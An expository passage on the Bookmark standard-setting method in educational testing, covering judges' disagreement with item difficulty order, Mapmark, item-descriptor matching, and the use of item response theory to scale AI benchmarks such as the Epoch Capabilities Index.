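Researchers could test this more directly by asking judges, after they place a bookmark, how likely the borderline test-taker is to succeed on several items on either side of it. If judges answer 90% for the item just before the bookmark, they have not been using RP67, even if they agree closely with one another. Researchers could then give half the judges examples of real 67% success rates and see whether that brings the answers, and the cuts from different booklets, closer together.

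## When judges disagree with the difficulty order

A bookmark splits the booklet in two, so a judge who thinks page 12 is easier than page 9 may find that no position fits their judgments. Item disordinality is the term for this disagreement between judges and the empirical difficulty order.

The British reading test from Cizek and colleagues shows what such a judge can do. If its 50 pages are sorted by their RP67 locations, pages 8 to 12 have locations of −1.29, −1.24, −0.98, −0.95 and −0.92. Suppose a judge thinks that the borderline pupil would reach 67% on pages 1 to 8 and 10 to 12, but not on page 9 or on anything after page 12. The judge could stop at page 9, skip over it, or look for a compromise:

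| Choice | Last page before the bookmark | Cut score | Pupils above the cut | Judgements contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first item that is too hard | 8 | −1.29 | 90% | 3 |
| Skip that item and continue | 12 | −0.92 | 82% | 1 |
| Go halfway between those two pages | 10 | −0.98 | 84% | 3 |
| Count the items the pupil can do | 11 | −0.95 | 83% | 2 |

(The percentages assume that abilities follow a standard normal distribution.)

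Stopping at page 9 is the most literal reading of the usual instructions, which are to mark the first page where the chance of success drops below 67%. But it overrides the judge's opinion of pages 10, 11 and 12, while skipping page 9 overrides only the opinion of that page. Two judges who agree about every item could therefore record cuts 0.37 apart by handling one page differently, and an analyst who saw only their bookmarks would conclude that they disagreed about the standard.

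When judges disagree with the difficulty order, stopping at the first "no" tends to make the cut too low, just as it does when judges are inconsistent. So judging some items harder than their place in the booklet and others easier doesn't cancel out across a panel.

Some disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose a judge's sense of each item's location has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The judge would then reverse pages 9 and 12 about 22% of the time. The judge would reverse two items only 0.03 apart, like those near the cuts in the Chinese mathematics test, 47% of the time, but this would hardly affect the cut. Adding items to fill gaps therefore produces more disputes about the order, most of them harmless. Reversals matter most when the items are far apart on the scale and close to the bookmark.

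### What judges report

According to Lin, two of the method's developers, Lewis and Green, said in 1997 that disagreement over the item order, called disordinality, was an outstanding issue in virtually all applications of the method. When Alaska set cuts for its high school graduation exam, 15% of the judges disagreed with the order and another 14% were neutral, but all but 12% said they would defend the resulting cuts. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 17% said they would defend the cuts even though they had not agreed with the item order.

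The Alaska question covered the whole booklet, so the answers don't show whether the disputed items were near a cut. A judge who objected to the order of two very easy items would have lowered agreement in the survey without changing any result.

Lewis and Green recommended that judges thoroughly discuss what each item measures and why it is harder than the one before. In a 2001 study by Skaggs and Tessema, these discussions did not completely resolve judges' disagreement with the difficulty order. One reason may be that asking why an item is harder than the one before assumes that it is. People can often think of a reason without believing that the item is harder.

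Interviews and surveys have revealed more about how well judges understand the procedure than about how they handle a page they think is misplaced, and a judge could understand the procedure without having a rule for such a page. Dawber and Lewis studied judges' thinking in 2002 and concluded that the judges interpreted the definition of mastery correctly and understood the method. Some judges' understanding improved between the first and second rounds, but most understood the method no better in the third round than in the second.

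Hein and Skaggs used focus groups to ask judges about their experience. Katz's (2019) review of research on how judges think, *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, groups their work with a similar study by Papageorgiou. Among other difficulties, these researchers found that judges had trouble with the wording of performance descriptions and with picturing a group of barely qualified students. Both problems can be hard to separate from disordinality, because a judge who is unsure what the borderline student knows may express that uncertainty as an objection to an item's position.

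Katz also warns that judges can describe only the mental steps they are aware of. A judge may sincerely report weighing every item near the bookmark, even though the choice came mainly from a general impression of the booklet.

A judge's bookmarks also cannot show whether the judge disagrees with the difficulty order. Engelhard's *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments* converts bookmarks into ratings by giving each item the performance level that the judge's bookmarks imply. It then uses an extended Rasch model to separate each item's judged difficulty from each judge's severity. In its example, six judges rate five items from 1 to 4, and the judges' average ratings range from 1.60 to 2.80, so some judges are clearly stricter than others. But ratings derived from bookmarks can never fall from one page to the next, so a judge who thinks page 12 is easier than page 9 will still appear to have rated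 it at least as hard.

Organisers could find the disputed items by asking judges for a separate yes or no on each page near the bookmark. If most of the panel rejects the same item's position, the item or its difficulty estimate may be flawed. If each judge objects to a different item, errors by individual judges are more likely.

### Why judges and data disagree

Judges can disagree with the difficulty order (disordinality) for several reasons, which call for different responses. Lewis and Green gave two: judges come from places with different curricula, and they may not be able to estimate difficulty accurately. The order itself can also be wrong, because the item difficulties were estimated with error or because some items depend on something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

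The judge and the data can both be right when pupils have followed different curricula. Suppose an item on fractions has a difficulty of −0.5 for pupils who have studied fractions and 0.5 for those who have not. A calibration that mixes equal numbers of both will put it near 0. A teacher whose pupils have all studied fractions will correctly think that the item comes too late in the booklet for them.

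The groups clearly differed on the four shared items that AQA left out of its science booklet, because chance is an unlikely explanation with about 5,000 candidates taking each test. Leaving out such items is reasonable when there are only a few (AQA had 18 shared items), but it can leave gaps in the booklet and part of the curriculum unrepresented.

Poor estimates are the judge's own error. Judges tend to pull their estimates towards the middle, but that alone can't explain disordinality, because it leaves the items in the same order. A judge must also be wrong about how difficult particular items are.

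One of AQA's judges complained that some later questions needed only simple recall, while some earlier ones needed more processing. The judge thought reading a graph should be harder than remembering that sodium floats on water. Reading a graph may well take more thought, but a pupil can often work out the answer from it, while a pupil who has forgotten a fact about sodium may have nothing to work from.

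Psychological research suggests how experts make this kind of mistake. Katz describes experiments in which people learned the prices of objects such as mobile phones, then estimated the prices of new ones. The model that generally fitted best assumed that people count an object's features and give the typical price of objects with a similar count. If judges estimate difficulty the same way, an item with several steps and a diagram will seem hard even when pupils find each step easy. This is still a hypothesis about judges, because Katz is proposing that such models be applied to standard setting.

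Training may not help judges much in ordering items by difficulty. In a 2002 study of an Angoff procedure, Clauser, Swanson and Harik found that judges ranked items little better after training, although they agreed much more closely on the overall level of their ratings.

Estimation error depends mainly on the number of test-takers. For a Rasch item of moderate difficulty, the standard error of b is roughly

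1 / √(0.2N)

where N is the number of responses. It is about 0.03 with 5,000 test-takers and 0.16 with 200. With 200 test-takers, two items that are really 0.32 apart, like pages 9 and 12, have about an 8% chance of appearing in the wrong order. With 5,000, the chance is negligible. Large state tests should therefore have little trouble from this source, except with items that are nearly tied. AQA had several such ties and no easy way to mark them in the booklet. Printing tied items as a group would tell judges not to look for a difference between them.

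Finally, an item may be easy or hard for a reason unrelated to the ability the scale measures. A mathematics problem, for example, can be hard because of its vocabulary. AQA suspected that some surprising item positions in its booklet came from questions with linked parts, such as the matching tasks. Judges tried to treat each part separately, so they assessed a different task from the one candidates had taken. Fixing or removing such items is better than discussing them, because discussion cannot make their positions meaningful.

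### Whether judges should defer to the data

A programme could tell judges to accept the order and concentrate on where to divide it. The psychometrician Michael Zieky considered this an advantage of the method, because judges who already know which items are hard can focus on their content. Accepting the order also suits a judge who has misjudged page 9 but is right about the other pages, because skipping that page then gives the better cut.

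The difficulty order is based on all test-takers, while the judge is thinking about a borderline one. When items discriminate unequally, the order for borderline test-takers can differ from the order for the whole group, although sorting items by their location at the chosen response probability removes this conflict if the model fits. A judge may also know that the borderline pupils were taught differently from the calibration sample, and telling that judge to defer to the booklet's order would discard useful information.

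More data can help only if judges interpret them correctly. Baron, Sireci and Slater (2020), in *Evaluating Panelists' Understanding of Standard Setting Data*, surveyed eight panels of teachers who were setting standards for an alternate assessment, a test for pupils whose disabilities prevent them from taking the general one. Many understood the data, but others did not, and some drew conclusions that the statistics on the panel's judgements did not support. It would be a mistake, for example, to treat close agreement among bookmarks as evidence that the items are in the right order. Organisers who print difficulty values in the booklet should check that judges can explain what the values mean.

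### Difficulty is not importance

Zieky also raised an objection that applies even if every judge accepts the order. The method treats all items on the same side of the bookmark alike, so judges cannot indicate that some matter more for the curriculum or a job. Lin gives the example of mathematics items that test problem-solving. These may be more important than items that test only knowledge, but they are usually harder, so they appear late in the booklet and are more likely to fall outside what a pupil must master.

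Poor teaching can have the same effect. If pupils have not been taught a skill, items that test it become harder and move towards the back of the booklet. Lin considers this an advantage of the method, because it makes the cut score sensitive to instruction. But it also means that a widely neglected skill can be left out of the description of what a proficient pupil should know, even if the curriculum requires it.

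Some apparent disordinality may also arise because judges are considering an item's importance instead of its difficulty. A judge who says that an item belongs earlier may mean that every competent person should be able to do it. Moving the item would not resolve this disagreement, because its position is based on how hard it was for the people who took the test.

The objection applies to any test with a single total score, since a candidate can pass while failing an essential item. In 1972 Robert Ebel proposed a method in which judges sort items separately by difficulty and by relevance, from "essential" to "questionable", then decide what percentage of the items in each combination a borderline candidate should answer correctly. Judges may find it hard to separate difficulty from relevance, especially if the essential items also tend to be the easy ones. If every passing candidate must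 have a particular skill, a separate requirement to pass the items that test it is clearer than any adjustment to the overall cut score.

### Human difficulty and AI difficulty

Teachers judging a school test have been pupils themselves. If the test-takers were AI models, the judges would still base their sense of difficulty on people, but the booklet would be ordered by how the models performed. The human order could also vary depending on whether difficulty means an expert's rating, the share of people who succeed, or the time a skilled person needs, which is the measure behind AI time horizons.

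*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison made for Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection of benchmarks with difficulty labels from IRT. People's judgements of which of two items was harder agreed more with these labels than with GPT-4's difficulty ratings. This suggests that human and statistical difficulty are related, but outperforming GPT-4's ratings is a weak test of whether judges would accept the order of a whole booklet.

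Even a high correlation between the two orders would leave many disputes. If human and model difficulty both follow normal distributions, the share of item pairs that they put in opposite orders is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where r is their correlation. It is 14% when r is 0.9 and 25% when r is 0.7. A 50-item booklet has 1,225 pairs, so at a correlation of 0.9 a judge would dispute about 176 of them. Most would be close together on the scale, but a panel needs to know about the ones near its cut, which an overall correlation does not reveal.

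The causes of disordinality in schools have close counterparts in AI. Developers train their models on different data and for different purposes, much as schools follow different curricula, so a task may be easy for one family of models and hard for another. Experts may judge a task by the features that make it slow for a person, such as the amount of code to read, even though a model can read it quickly. A task can also measure something other than capability. If a model refuses a dangerous task and the evaluator records a failure, the task will appear harder than it is.

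Estimation error is likely to be much larger in AI evaluation, because an evaluator has far fewer models than a school system has pupils. By the earlier formula, one attempt each by 12 models would give a standard error of about 0.65, and two items 0.32 apart would appear in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for their non-agentic benchmarks and gave each up to 32 attempts per item. With 384 responses per item, the standard error falls to 0.11 and the chance of a reversal to about 2%. These rough figures assume that the Rasch model correctly describes every AI model's performance. Repeated attempts by the same model cannot show that the items would have the same difficulty order for a different model.

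Sun and colleagues also left out one model at a time and re-estimated the difficulties, and the results suggested that 12 models were enough for stable estimates. This is good evidence that no single model determines the order, but weaker evidence that model families share an order, because the remaining eleven models are still of different kinds. A more direct check would follow AQA's example by estimating difficulties separately for each developer's models and looking for items whose positions differ. The study's 25 benchmarks include 717 biology questions but no cybersecurity benchmark, so they cannot show whether models share an order on tasks such as breaking into a network.

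For a Bookmark cut, the booklet has to use the models' order. Consider four made-up tasks, all with a discrimination of 1:

| Task | Time a human expert needs | Location for models at RP67 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | −0.6 |
| B | 6 hours | 0.1 |
| C | 2 hours | 0.9 |
| D | 20 minutes | 1.6 |

Suppose a judge expects a borderline model to complete any task an expert can do in two hours. If the booklet orders tasks by human time, they appear as A, D, C, B, and the judge can place the bookmark neatly after C. The common rule gives a cut of 0.9. But this cut doesn't match the judge's opinion, because a model at 0.9 has an 82% chance of success on B, which the judge thought was beyond it, and only a 50% chance on D, which the judge thought it could do.

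In the booklet ordered by the models' results, the same judge reaches B on the second page. Stopping there sets the cut at −0.6, while skipping B sets it at 1.6. The disagreement now changes the cut much more, but the judge can see it and reconsider. An expert might still reject this booklet because it puts a six-hour task before a 20-minute one, and might reject the booklet ordered by human time because human time predicts the models' results so badly.

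Printing the expert's time on each page of the model-ordered booklet would show judges these conflicts, and the bookmark would still correspond to a point on the ability scale. Organisers could also ask a few experts to compare the difficulty of pairs of tasks before the panel meets. If the experts reverse the booklet's order for many widely separated pairs near the likely cut, a single bookmark is probably the wrong way to record their judgement.

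## Mapmark, item-descriptor matching and later alternatives

Several later methods keep the ordered items but ask judges for something other than a single bookmark. The testing company ACT developed Mapmark, the closest of these to the Bookmark method, for the US national assessment's grade 12 mathematics test, which needed new cut scores. According to NCES's *Mathematics Achievement Levels*, the governing board had revised the test's framework to make it more challenging, and a field test in spring 2004 provided a new scale.

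### How Mapmark works

In *The Mapmark Standard Setting Method*, Schulz and Mitzel describe the four-day meeting in November 2004 at which 31 judges set three cuts, for Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The first round was a Bookmark session at RP67, except that the item map was a chart with the ability scale running up the side. Each item was placed at its location on the scale, in a column for its content area, such as algebra or data analysis. Judges could therefore see how much harder one item was than another, which the page order of a booklet doesn't show.

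The judges spent nine hours working out what knowledge each item required, ticking items off on the map as they went, and then placed their bookmarks. The organisers told them to read past the first item that seemed too hard and to consider placing a bookmark anywhere in the range of items they were unsure about.

In the second round, the judges put the booklet aside and worked with groups of items. ACT had sorted the items into 23 narrow domains, such as "Angles", and merged some of them to give 16 domain scores. A chart listed, for every point on the scale, the percentage of each domain's items that a student at that point would be expected to get right. Here are four of the domains at the panel's median Proficient cut and at one judge's higher cut. (Schulz and Mitzel disguised the scale to keep the real cuts confidential.)

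| Domain | Median cut, 72 | One judge's cut, 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Common data displays | 88% | 93% |
| Elementary probability and sampling | 63% | 74% |
| Multistep number problems | 45% | 63% |
| Abstract reasoning about data | 16% | 27% |

For each domain, the judges said whether the percentage at the median cut was too high, too low or about right for a borderline student. They then chose a point on the scale. In the third round, they discussed their reasons for about 90 minutes and chose again. In the fourth, they saw what percentage of students would reach each level and made a final choice.

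This procedure deals with item gaps directly, because a judge can choose 73 even if no item is located there. A misplaced item also matters less, because the judge looks at the average for a group of items. The procedure partly answers Zieky's objection that a bookmark ignores importance, because judges could give more weight to the domains that the performance level description emphasised.

The domain percentages don't depend on the response probability (RP) either, so Schulz and Mitzel expected the later rounds to reduce its influence. They report that field trials with different RPs were consistent with this. But the organisers still circled scores of 67% on the chart and advised judges to concentrate on domains near that figure. They also said that a domain score would be about 67% if its items were spread evenly above and below the cut, which is true only if the items are close to the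 cut. For two items with a discrimination of 1, one located 2 units above the cut and the other 2 units below, the expected score is 58%.

Judges could still find that no point on the scale fitted their opinion. A judge who accepted 63% on probability but wanted about 61% on multistep problems would have to choose between scale points 72 and 80. The organisers spent most of the instruction time for this step on such conflicts, and told judges to use the level descriptions to decide which domains mattered most.

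Of the 29 judges who completed the last questionnaire, 28 said they would definitely or probably sign a statement recommending the levels. In an independent review, *Evaluation of the standard setting on the 2005 grade 12 national assessment*, Sireci, Hauger and colleagues (2009) judged the process sound and the levels valid for reporting results, although comparisons with outside data were equivocal.

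### The trial against Angoff

In a pilot study for the same test, 21 judges used Mapmark and 20 others used a version of the Angoff method. Both panels worked through four rounds, and each split into two groups that rated overlapping sets of 107 and 109 items. Wyse gives these cuts, on a scale from 100 to 400, with the percentage of students above each:

| Level | Angoff, round 1 | Angoff, round 3 | Mapmark, round 1 |
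|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 249 (54%) | 244 (59%) | 243 (60%) |
| Proficient | 286 (15%) | 280 (20%) | 266 (34%) |
| Advanced | 318 (1.5%) | 308 (3.7%) | 312 (2.7%) |

In the first round, the Mapmark cuts were lower than the Angoff cuts at every level. At Proficient they were 20 points lower, and more than twice as many students would have passed. A 20-point difference is too large to attribute to the choice of judges. The individual judges' Proficient cuts have standard deviations of about 8 points for Angoff and 12 for Mapmark, so if the judges were independent, the difference between the panels has a standard error of about 3 points.

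The 6-point gap at Basic is between the judges' mean cut for Angoff and the judges' median cut for Mapmark. The 21 Mapmark cuts average 237, so comparing means would double the gap to 12 points.

Wyse compares the methods only in the first round, because Mapmark judges stop placing bookmarks after that. The comparison is therefore between Angoff and an ordinary Bookmark round, and provides little evidence about whether the domain chart helps. The Angoff cuts also fell in later rounds. By the third round, the Angoff cut for Advanced was below Mapmark's first-round cut, but the one for Proficient was still 14 points above Mapmark's.

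Reckase attributed the low Mapmark cuts to item gaps, while Schulz suggested that they were low because some judges had stopped too early, at items that seemed to be out of order.

Wyse's reanalysis shows that gaps between items were much too small to explain the Proficient result. Each Mapmark judge's bookmarked item was 1 to 4 points from the next one. The average distance was 1.7 points at Basic, 1.9 at Proficient and 1.4 at Advanced, and these are the largest shortfalls that gaps could have caused.

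The Angoff cuts also had a problem at Basic. Wyse converted each judge's estimate for each item into the ability it implied, then compared those abilities with the judge's overall cut. At Basic, those abilities averaged 8.9 points below the cut, which suggests that the cut was too high. For one judge the difference was 20 points, enough to change the share of students above that judge's cut by 22 percentage points. At the other two levels, the panel's average differences were less than 1 point.

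If both corrections are right, they more than account for the gap at Basic. The Angoff cut would fall to about 240 and the Mapmark cut would rise to at most 245, so Mapmark would be the stricter method. Because the cuts move in opposite directions, the corrections together change the difference between them by up to 10.5 points. Wyse instead adds the corrections with their signs and gets 7.2 points, close to the observed 6. The Angoff correction is rough, though, because some judges gave borderline students a lower chance of success than guessing would, and no ability on the scale corresponds to such an estimate.

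At Proficient, the same corrections leave about 18 of the 20 points unexplained. Schulz's explanation could account for those 18 points, but Wyse's measures cannot detect a judge who stops early. With gaps of just under two points between pages, the average judge would have had to stop about ten pages too soon, which is a large error for a few misplaced items to cause. Wyse also suggests that the two panels may have understood "proficient" differently.

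### Matching items to descriptions

In item-descriptor matching, judges read the items in order of difficulty, as in the Bookmark method, but for each one they choose the performance level description that most closely matches the knowledge and skills needed to answer it. They don't estimate a probability or imagine a borderline test-taker. Ferrara and colleagues trace the method to work on Maryland's school tests in the early 1990s. They argue that it suits teachers, who are used to working out what a question requires but not to predicting success rates.

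The matches rarely change cleanly from one level to the next. Consider ten items, all with a discrimination of 1, that a judge has matched to Basic or Proficient:

| Item | Location at RP67 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | Basic |
| 2 | −0.9 | Basic |
| 3 | −0.5 | Basic |
| 4 | −0.1 | Proficient |
| 5 | 0.2 | Basic |
| 6 | 0.5 | Proficient |
| 7 | 0.7 | Basic |
| 8 | 1.0 | Proficient |
| 9 | 1.4 | Proficient |
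| 10 | 1.9 | Proficient |

The mixed zone, which Ferrara and colleagues call the threshold region, starts at the first item matched to the higher level after a steady run of matches to the lower level. It ends just before the first run of three matches to the higher level. Here it covers items 4 to 7, and the cut score falls somewhere inside it.

Ferrara and colleagues prefer to have the judge re-examine the zone and choose the first item that fits the Proficient description better than the Basic one. If that is item 6, the cut is 0.5. Analysts can instead take the midpoint between the zone's first and last items, which is 0.30. They can also fit a logistic regression, which models how the chance of a "Proficient" match rises with location, and put the cut where that chance is 50%. With all ten items, this also gives 0.30. Or they can use the first item above the zone, which gives 1.0. If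 abilities follow a standard normal distribution, 38% of test-takers are above a cut of 0.30 but only 16% are above 1.0.

The mixed zone makes disagreement with the difficulty order visible. A judge who thinks item 4 is harder than its position suggests can write "Proficient" beside it and continue, without deciding whether to stop there. The organisers can then see from the written matches which items caused the disagreement.

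But test-takers at a level may still fail items matched to it. A test-taker exactly at 0.30 has chances of 50%, 40% and 29% on items 8, 9 and 10, and so would get only about 1.2 of the three clearest Proficient items right on average. The cut marks where Proficient work begins, so a board that wants "proficient" to mean reliable success on such work would need a higher cut.

### The response probability in matching

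Judges using this method never hear about the response probability (RP), but it still affects the result. Switching to RP50 lowers every item location in the example by 0.71. The judge's matches don't depend on the RP, so they stay the same and the midpoint cut falls from 0.30 to −0.41. This raises the share of test-takers above the cut from 38% to 66%. Even a judge who matches every item correctly can't compensate for the change, as a faultless Bookmark judge can.

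If the items had unequal discriminations, a new RP could also swap items 7 and 8. The booklet would then no longer contain three Proficient matches in a row, so the rule would not define an upper end for the mixed zone.

Ferrara and colleagues call the RP a policy decision and want policymakers and other interested groups to help choose it. Dividing the work this way is fair if those groups see how the choice affects the cut score. The method removes an instruction that judges often fail to follow, but whoever sets the scale still controls the RP's full effect on the cut score.

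### Two applications

In April 2000 a large urban school district used the method to set pass marks for two high school examinations. It wanted a single cut, so the judges compared items with one description of a passing student. The organisers ordered the items by the percentage of students who had answered them correctly and calculated scale scores at RP50.

The science judges' mixed zones varied widely. One covered items 21 to 30 and another items 17 to 47. After discussion, the panel settled on items 20 to 41. The five judges whose results Ferrara and colleagues list then put their cuts at 190, 191, 193, 200 and 200. None of the five changed their cuts after another discussion.

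The judges agreed only after the organisers showed them the pass rates, asked for some convergence and changed the question. The new question was which item is the first that students must answer correctly to show that they know enough science to pass. The judges then set the cut between items 29 and 30, which passed 64% of students. This is limited evidence for matching, because the new question was much closer to the one that Bookmark judges answer.

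In 2007, three panels used the method again to set two cuts each in biology, environmental science and English. No median moved by more than 3.5 pages between the two rounds, and the spread of the judges' cuts narrowed for all six. The range for the Basic biology cut shrank from 17 pages to 2. Ferrara and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works, but agreement had been misleading at the 2004 literacy session.

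Matching also depends heavily on the descriptions. CRESST (1995), a summary from a research centre on educational testing, reports a study of the level descriptions for the national mathematics assessment. One description for fourth-graders asked them to "estimate with whole numbers", while one for a higher level asked them to use whole numbers to estimate. No judge could reliably assign an item to one and not the other. The study also warned against concluding that students at a given level could do what its description said.

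When Ferrara and colleagues wrote in 2008, no research had examined how judges think while they match items to descriptors. Kanistra's book-length study, *Evaluating the Item Descriptor (ID) Matching Method*, uses in-person and online workshops to evaluate the method and adds a quantitative way to calculate the cut score.

### Embedded standard setting

If judges can match a finished item to a level, item writers can aim for a level from the start. In *Embedded Standard Setting*, Lewis and Cook (2020) propose using the writers' decisions about levels in place of a separate workshop. Lewis co-developed the Bookmark method, but he and Cook argue that careful test design makes traditional standard setting "redundant at best and contradictory at worst". If the writers have already decided what Proficient work looks like, a later panel can only repeat that decision or conflict with it.

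The writers assign each item to a level, test-takers' answers determine its location, and the cut goes where the assignments and locations agree best. The ten-item example illustrates this if its matches are treated as the writers' assignments. A cut should have as few Proficient items below it and as few Basic items above it as possible. Placing it between items 3 and 4 contradicts two assignments, because Basic items 5 and 7 are above it. Placing it between items 5 and 6, or between 7 and 8, also contradicts two. Counting contradictions alone therefore leaves three possible cuts.

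Another rule is to choose the cut with the smallest total distance to the items that contradict it. Any cut between 0.2 and 0.5 gives the minimum total of 0.8, so this rule excludes the other two positions but doesn't select a single cut within that range. With more items, the range would usually be narrower.

The approach makes writers' mistakes easier to find, since an item written as Basic that turns out to be very hard needs an explanation. It also gives a few writers much of the influence a panel would have had. If a programme drops or reassigns every item that does not fit, the remaining items will agree well with the cut even if the writers misunderstood the standard. A fairer check would be to set the cut with one set of items and see how well it separates the levels in a new set.

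### Language models as matchers

Developers could also have a language model match items to written descriptions. The model could read thousands of items and record a reason for each match. The natural test is to compare its matches with those of experienced judges, but a high agreement rate would not be enough, because a single disagreement can move the cut in either direction. Suppose a model agrees with the judge on nine of the ten items in the example, a rate of 90%. If it differs only on item 7, which it calls Proficient, the mixed zone covers only items 4 and 5, and the midpoint cut falls from 0.30 to 0.05. If it differs only on item 4, which it calls Basic, the cut rises to 0.60.

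An evaluation should therefore compare the resulting cut scores as well as the matches, vary the wording of the descriptions, and use more than one model. Running the same model many times can show whether its answers are stable, but the runs are not independent judges, because the model can misread a description the same way every time.

### What each method asks of judges

| Method | The judgement | What it takes from IRT |
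|---|---|---|
| Angoff | A borderline test-taker's chance of success on every item | Nothing, unless the programme reports abilities |
| Bookmark | The last item on which that chance reaches the RP | Item order and locations at the RP |
| Mapmark | A bookmark, then acceptable domain scores and a point on the scale | Locations at the RP, and expected domain scores at every ability |
| Item-descriptor matching | The level that each item's demands match, then a cut in the mixed zone | Item order and locations at the RP |
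| Embedded standard setting | The level that each item is meant to represent | Locations at the RP |

Item-descriptor matching can rely less on IRT than the table suggests, since the science panel ordered its items by percentage correct. Judges would also not have to picture a borderline AI model. Mapmark depends on IRT the most. Its chart predicts the score in every domain from a single ability, so it cannot represent a student who is strong in algebra and weak in geometry. If such students are common, judges may choose a cut because of a predicted geometry score that many students at that cut will not achieve.

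## How AI benchmarks are scaled with item response theory

An evaluator has to estimate how difficult AI tasks are for AI models before putting them in an ordered booklet. The data form a table with a row for each model, a column for each task and a success rate in each cell. The evaluator has to estimate both the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from this table, since neither is known beforehand. Many cells are often empty because nobody has tried every model on every task.

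In this made-up example, each model attempted only two of the three tasks, many times each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 38% | |
| Model B | | 73% | 38% |

The two models have the same average, but B did much better on the one task they both attempted. Under the Rasch model, ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b, where θ is ability and b is task difficulty. On task 2 this is −0.49 for A and 0.99 for B, so B's ability is about 1.5 higher. If A's ability is 0, B's is 1.5 and the tasks have difficulties of about −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0. With these values, the predictions for the empty cells are that A would succeed on task 3 about 12% of the time and B would succeed on task 1 about 92% of the time.

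Real tables never fit this neatly, so software searches for the values that fit best overall. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) describe a common procedure and apply it to game-playing programs, treating each video game as an item. The procedure starts with rough estimates of ability, such as the number of games each program won. It estimates the games' difficulty and discrimination as if those abilities were correct, then re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the values settle. A game has negative discrimination if weaker programs tend to do better on it than stronger ones, and such a game probably doesn't belong in the test.

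A school test has thousands of test-takers and few items, while an AI benchmark usually has few models and many items. The Rasch model treats abilities and difficulties symmetrically, so the earlier rule for standard errors, 1/√(0.2N), works for both. With 5,000 pupils and 49 items, the standard error is about 0.03 for an item and 0.32 for a pupil. With 12 models making one attempt each at 717 questions, it is about 0.65 for an item and 0.08 for a model. A typical table of AI results is therefore good for its usual purpose, ranking models, but poor for ordering the items in a booklet.

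### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids the problem of ordering items by treating a whole benchmark as one item. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the two-parameter model with an average score in place of the probability of success. σ is the S-shaped curve, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

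Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model and benchmark pairs had no score. They had dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. They then used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for large values.

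The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as in any IRT model. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

The published index uses different units. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

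One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average, but the errors followed a pattern. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher.

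The index still cannot rank tasks by difficulty. Suppose every task in one benchmark has a difficulty of 0, while another has half its tasks at −3 and half at 3. A model with an ability of 0 would score 50% on both, although it would have a 50% chance of solving each task on the first, and a 95% chance on the easy half and a 5% chance on the hard half of the second. The benchmarks' slopes would differ, because a model with an ability of 1 would score 73% on the first and only 55% on the second. That difference shows that the second benchmark's tasks are more spread out in difficulty, but not which ones are hard.

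A booklet made from the index would have 38 pages, each containing an entire benchmark. The response probability would also lose its meaning, since a model could score 67% by always solving two thirds of the tasks and never solving the rest. Ho and colleagues used averages because results for individual questions were unavailable for many benchmarks. They acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even though no model's answers had changed.

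### Calibrating individual tasks

Researchers first applied item-level calibration to language models largely to save money. Projects such as tinyBenchmarks and metabench use it to estimate a model's full score from a small selection of questions. Two 2026 studies are more useful for building a booklet because they examine item difficulty closely.

Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks using 12 models, which they chose to cover a wide range of ability. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model attempted every problem in four small sets of competition mathematics 32 times, but attempted most questions in science, medicine and logic only four times. A biology question therefore had 48 responses, which gives a standard error of about 0.32.

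The results for four benchmarks of agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, came from another group. These results covered 15 to 66 models, with one attempt each, so the standard errors are about 0.3 to 0.6.

Sun and colleagues used the Rasch model. They also tried letting discrimination vary between items, but the simpler model scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks under a criterion that penalises extra parameters. On the other four, the more complex fit was unreliable. Equal discriminations would be convenient for a booklet, because the items would keep the same order at every response probability. But the Rasch model would score better even if discriminations differed moderately, because there were too few AI models to measure the differences well. Wrongly assuming equal discriminations can bias a Bookmark cut more than an item gap does.

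Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used 6,612 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, as test-takers. They analyzed the checkpoints' answers to 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The models were small, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on 25 mixtures of data. The aim was to predict from the smaller models which mixture would produce the best billion-parameter model.

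Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions using models trained on five of the mixtures, then used 50 questions per benchmark to estimate the abilities of models trained on the other 20. On seven of the ten benchmarks, their predictions matched or beat those of the usual methods. Abilities estimated from a benchmark's easier half also predicted how performance on the harder half would improve with more training.

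The method produced no useful trend on the other three benchmarks, which Truong and colleagues attribute to questions that were too alike. The standard deviation of question difficulty was only 0.19 on one of them, BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on a science benchmark where the method worked. Judges using a booklet made from BoolQ could therefore move the bookmark many pages without changing the cut score much.

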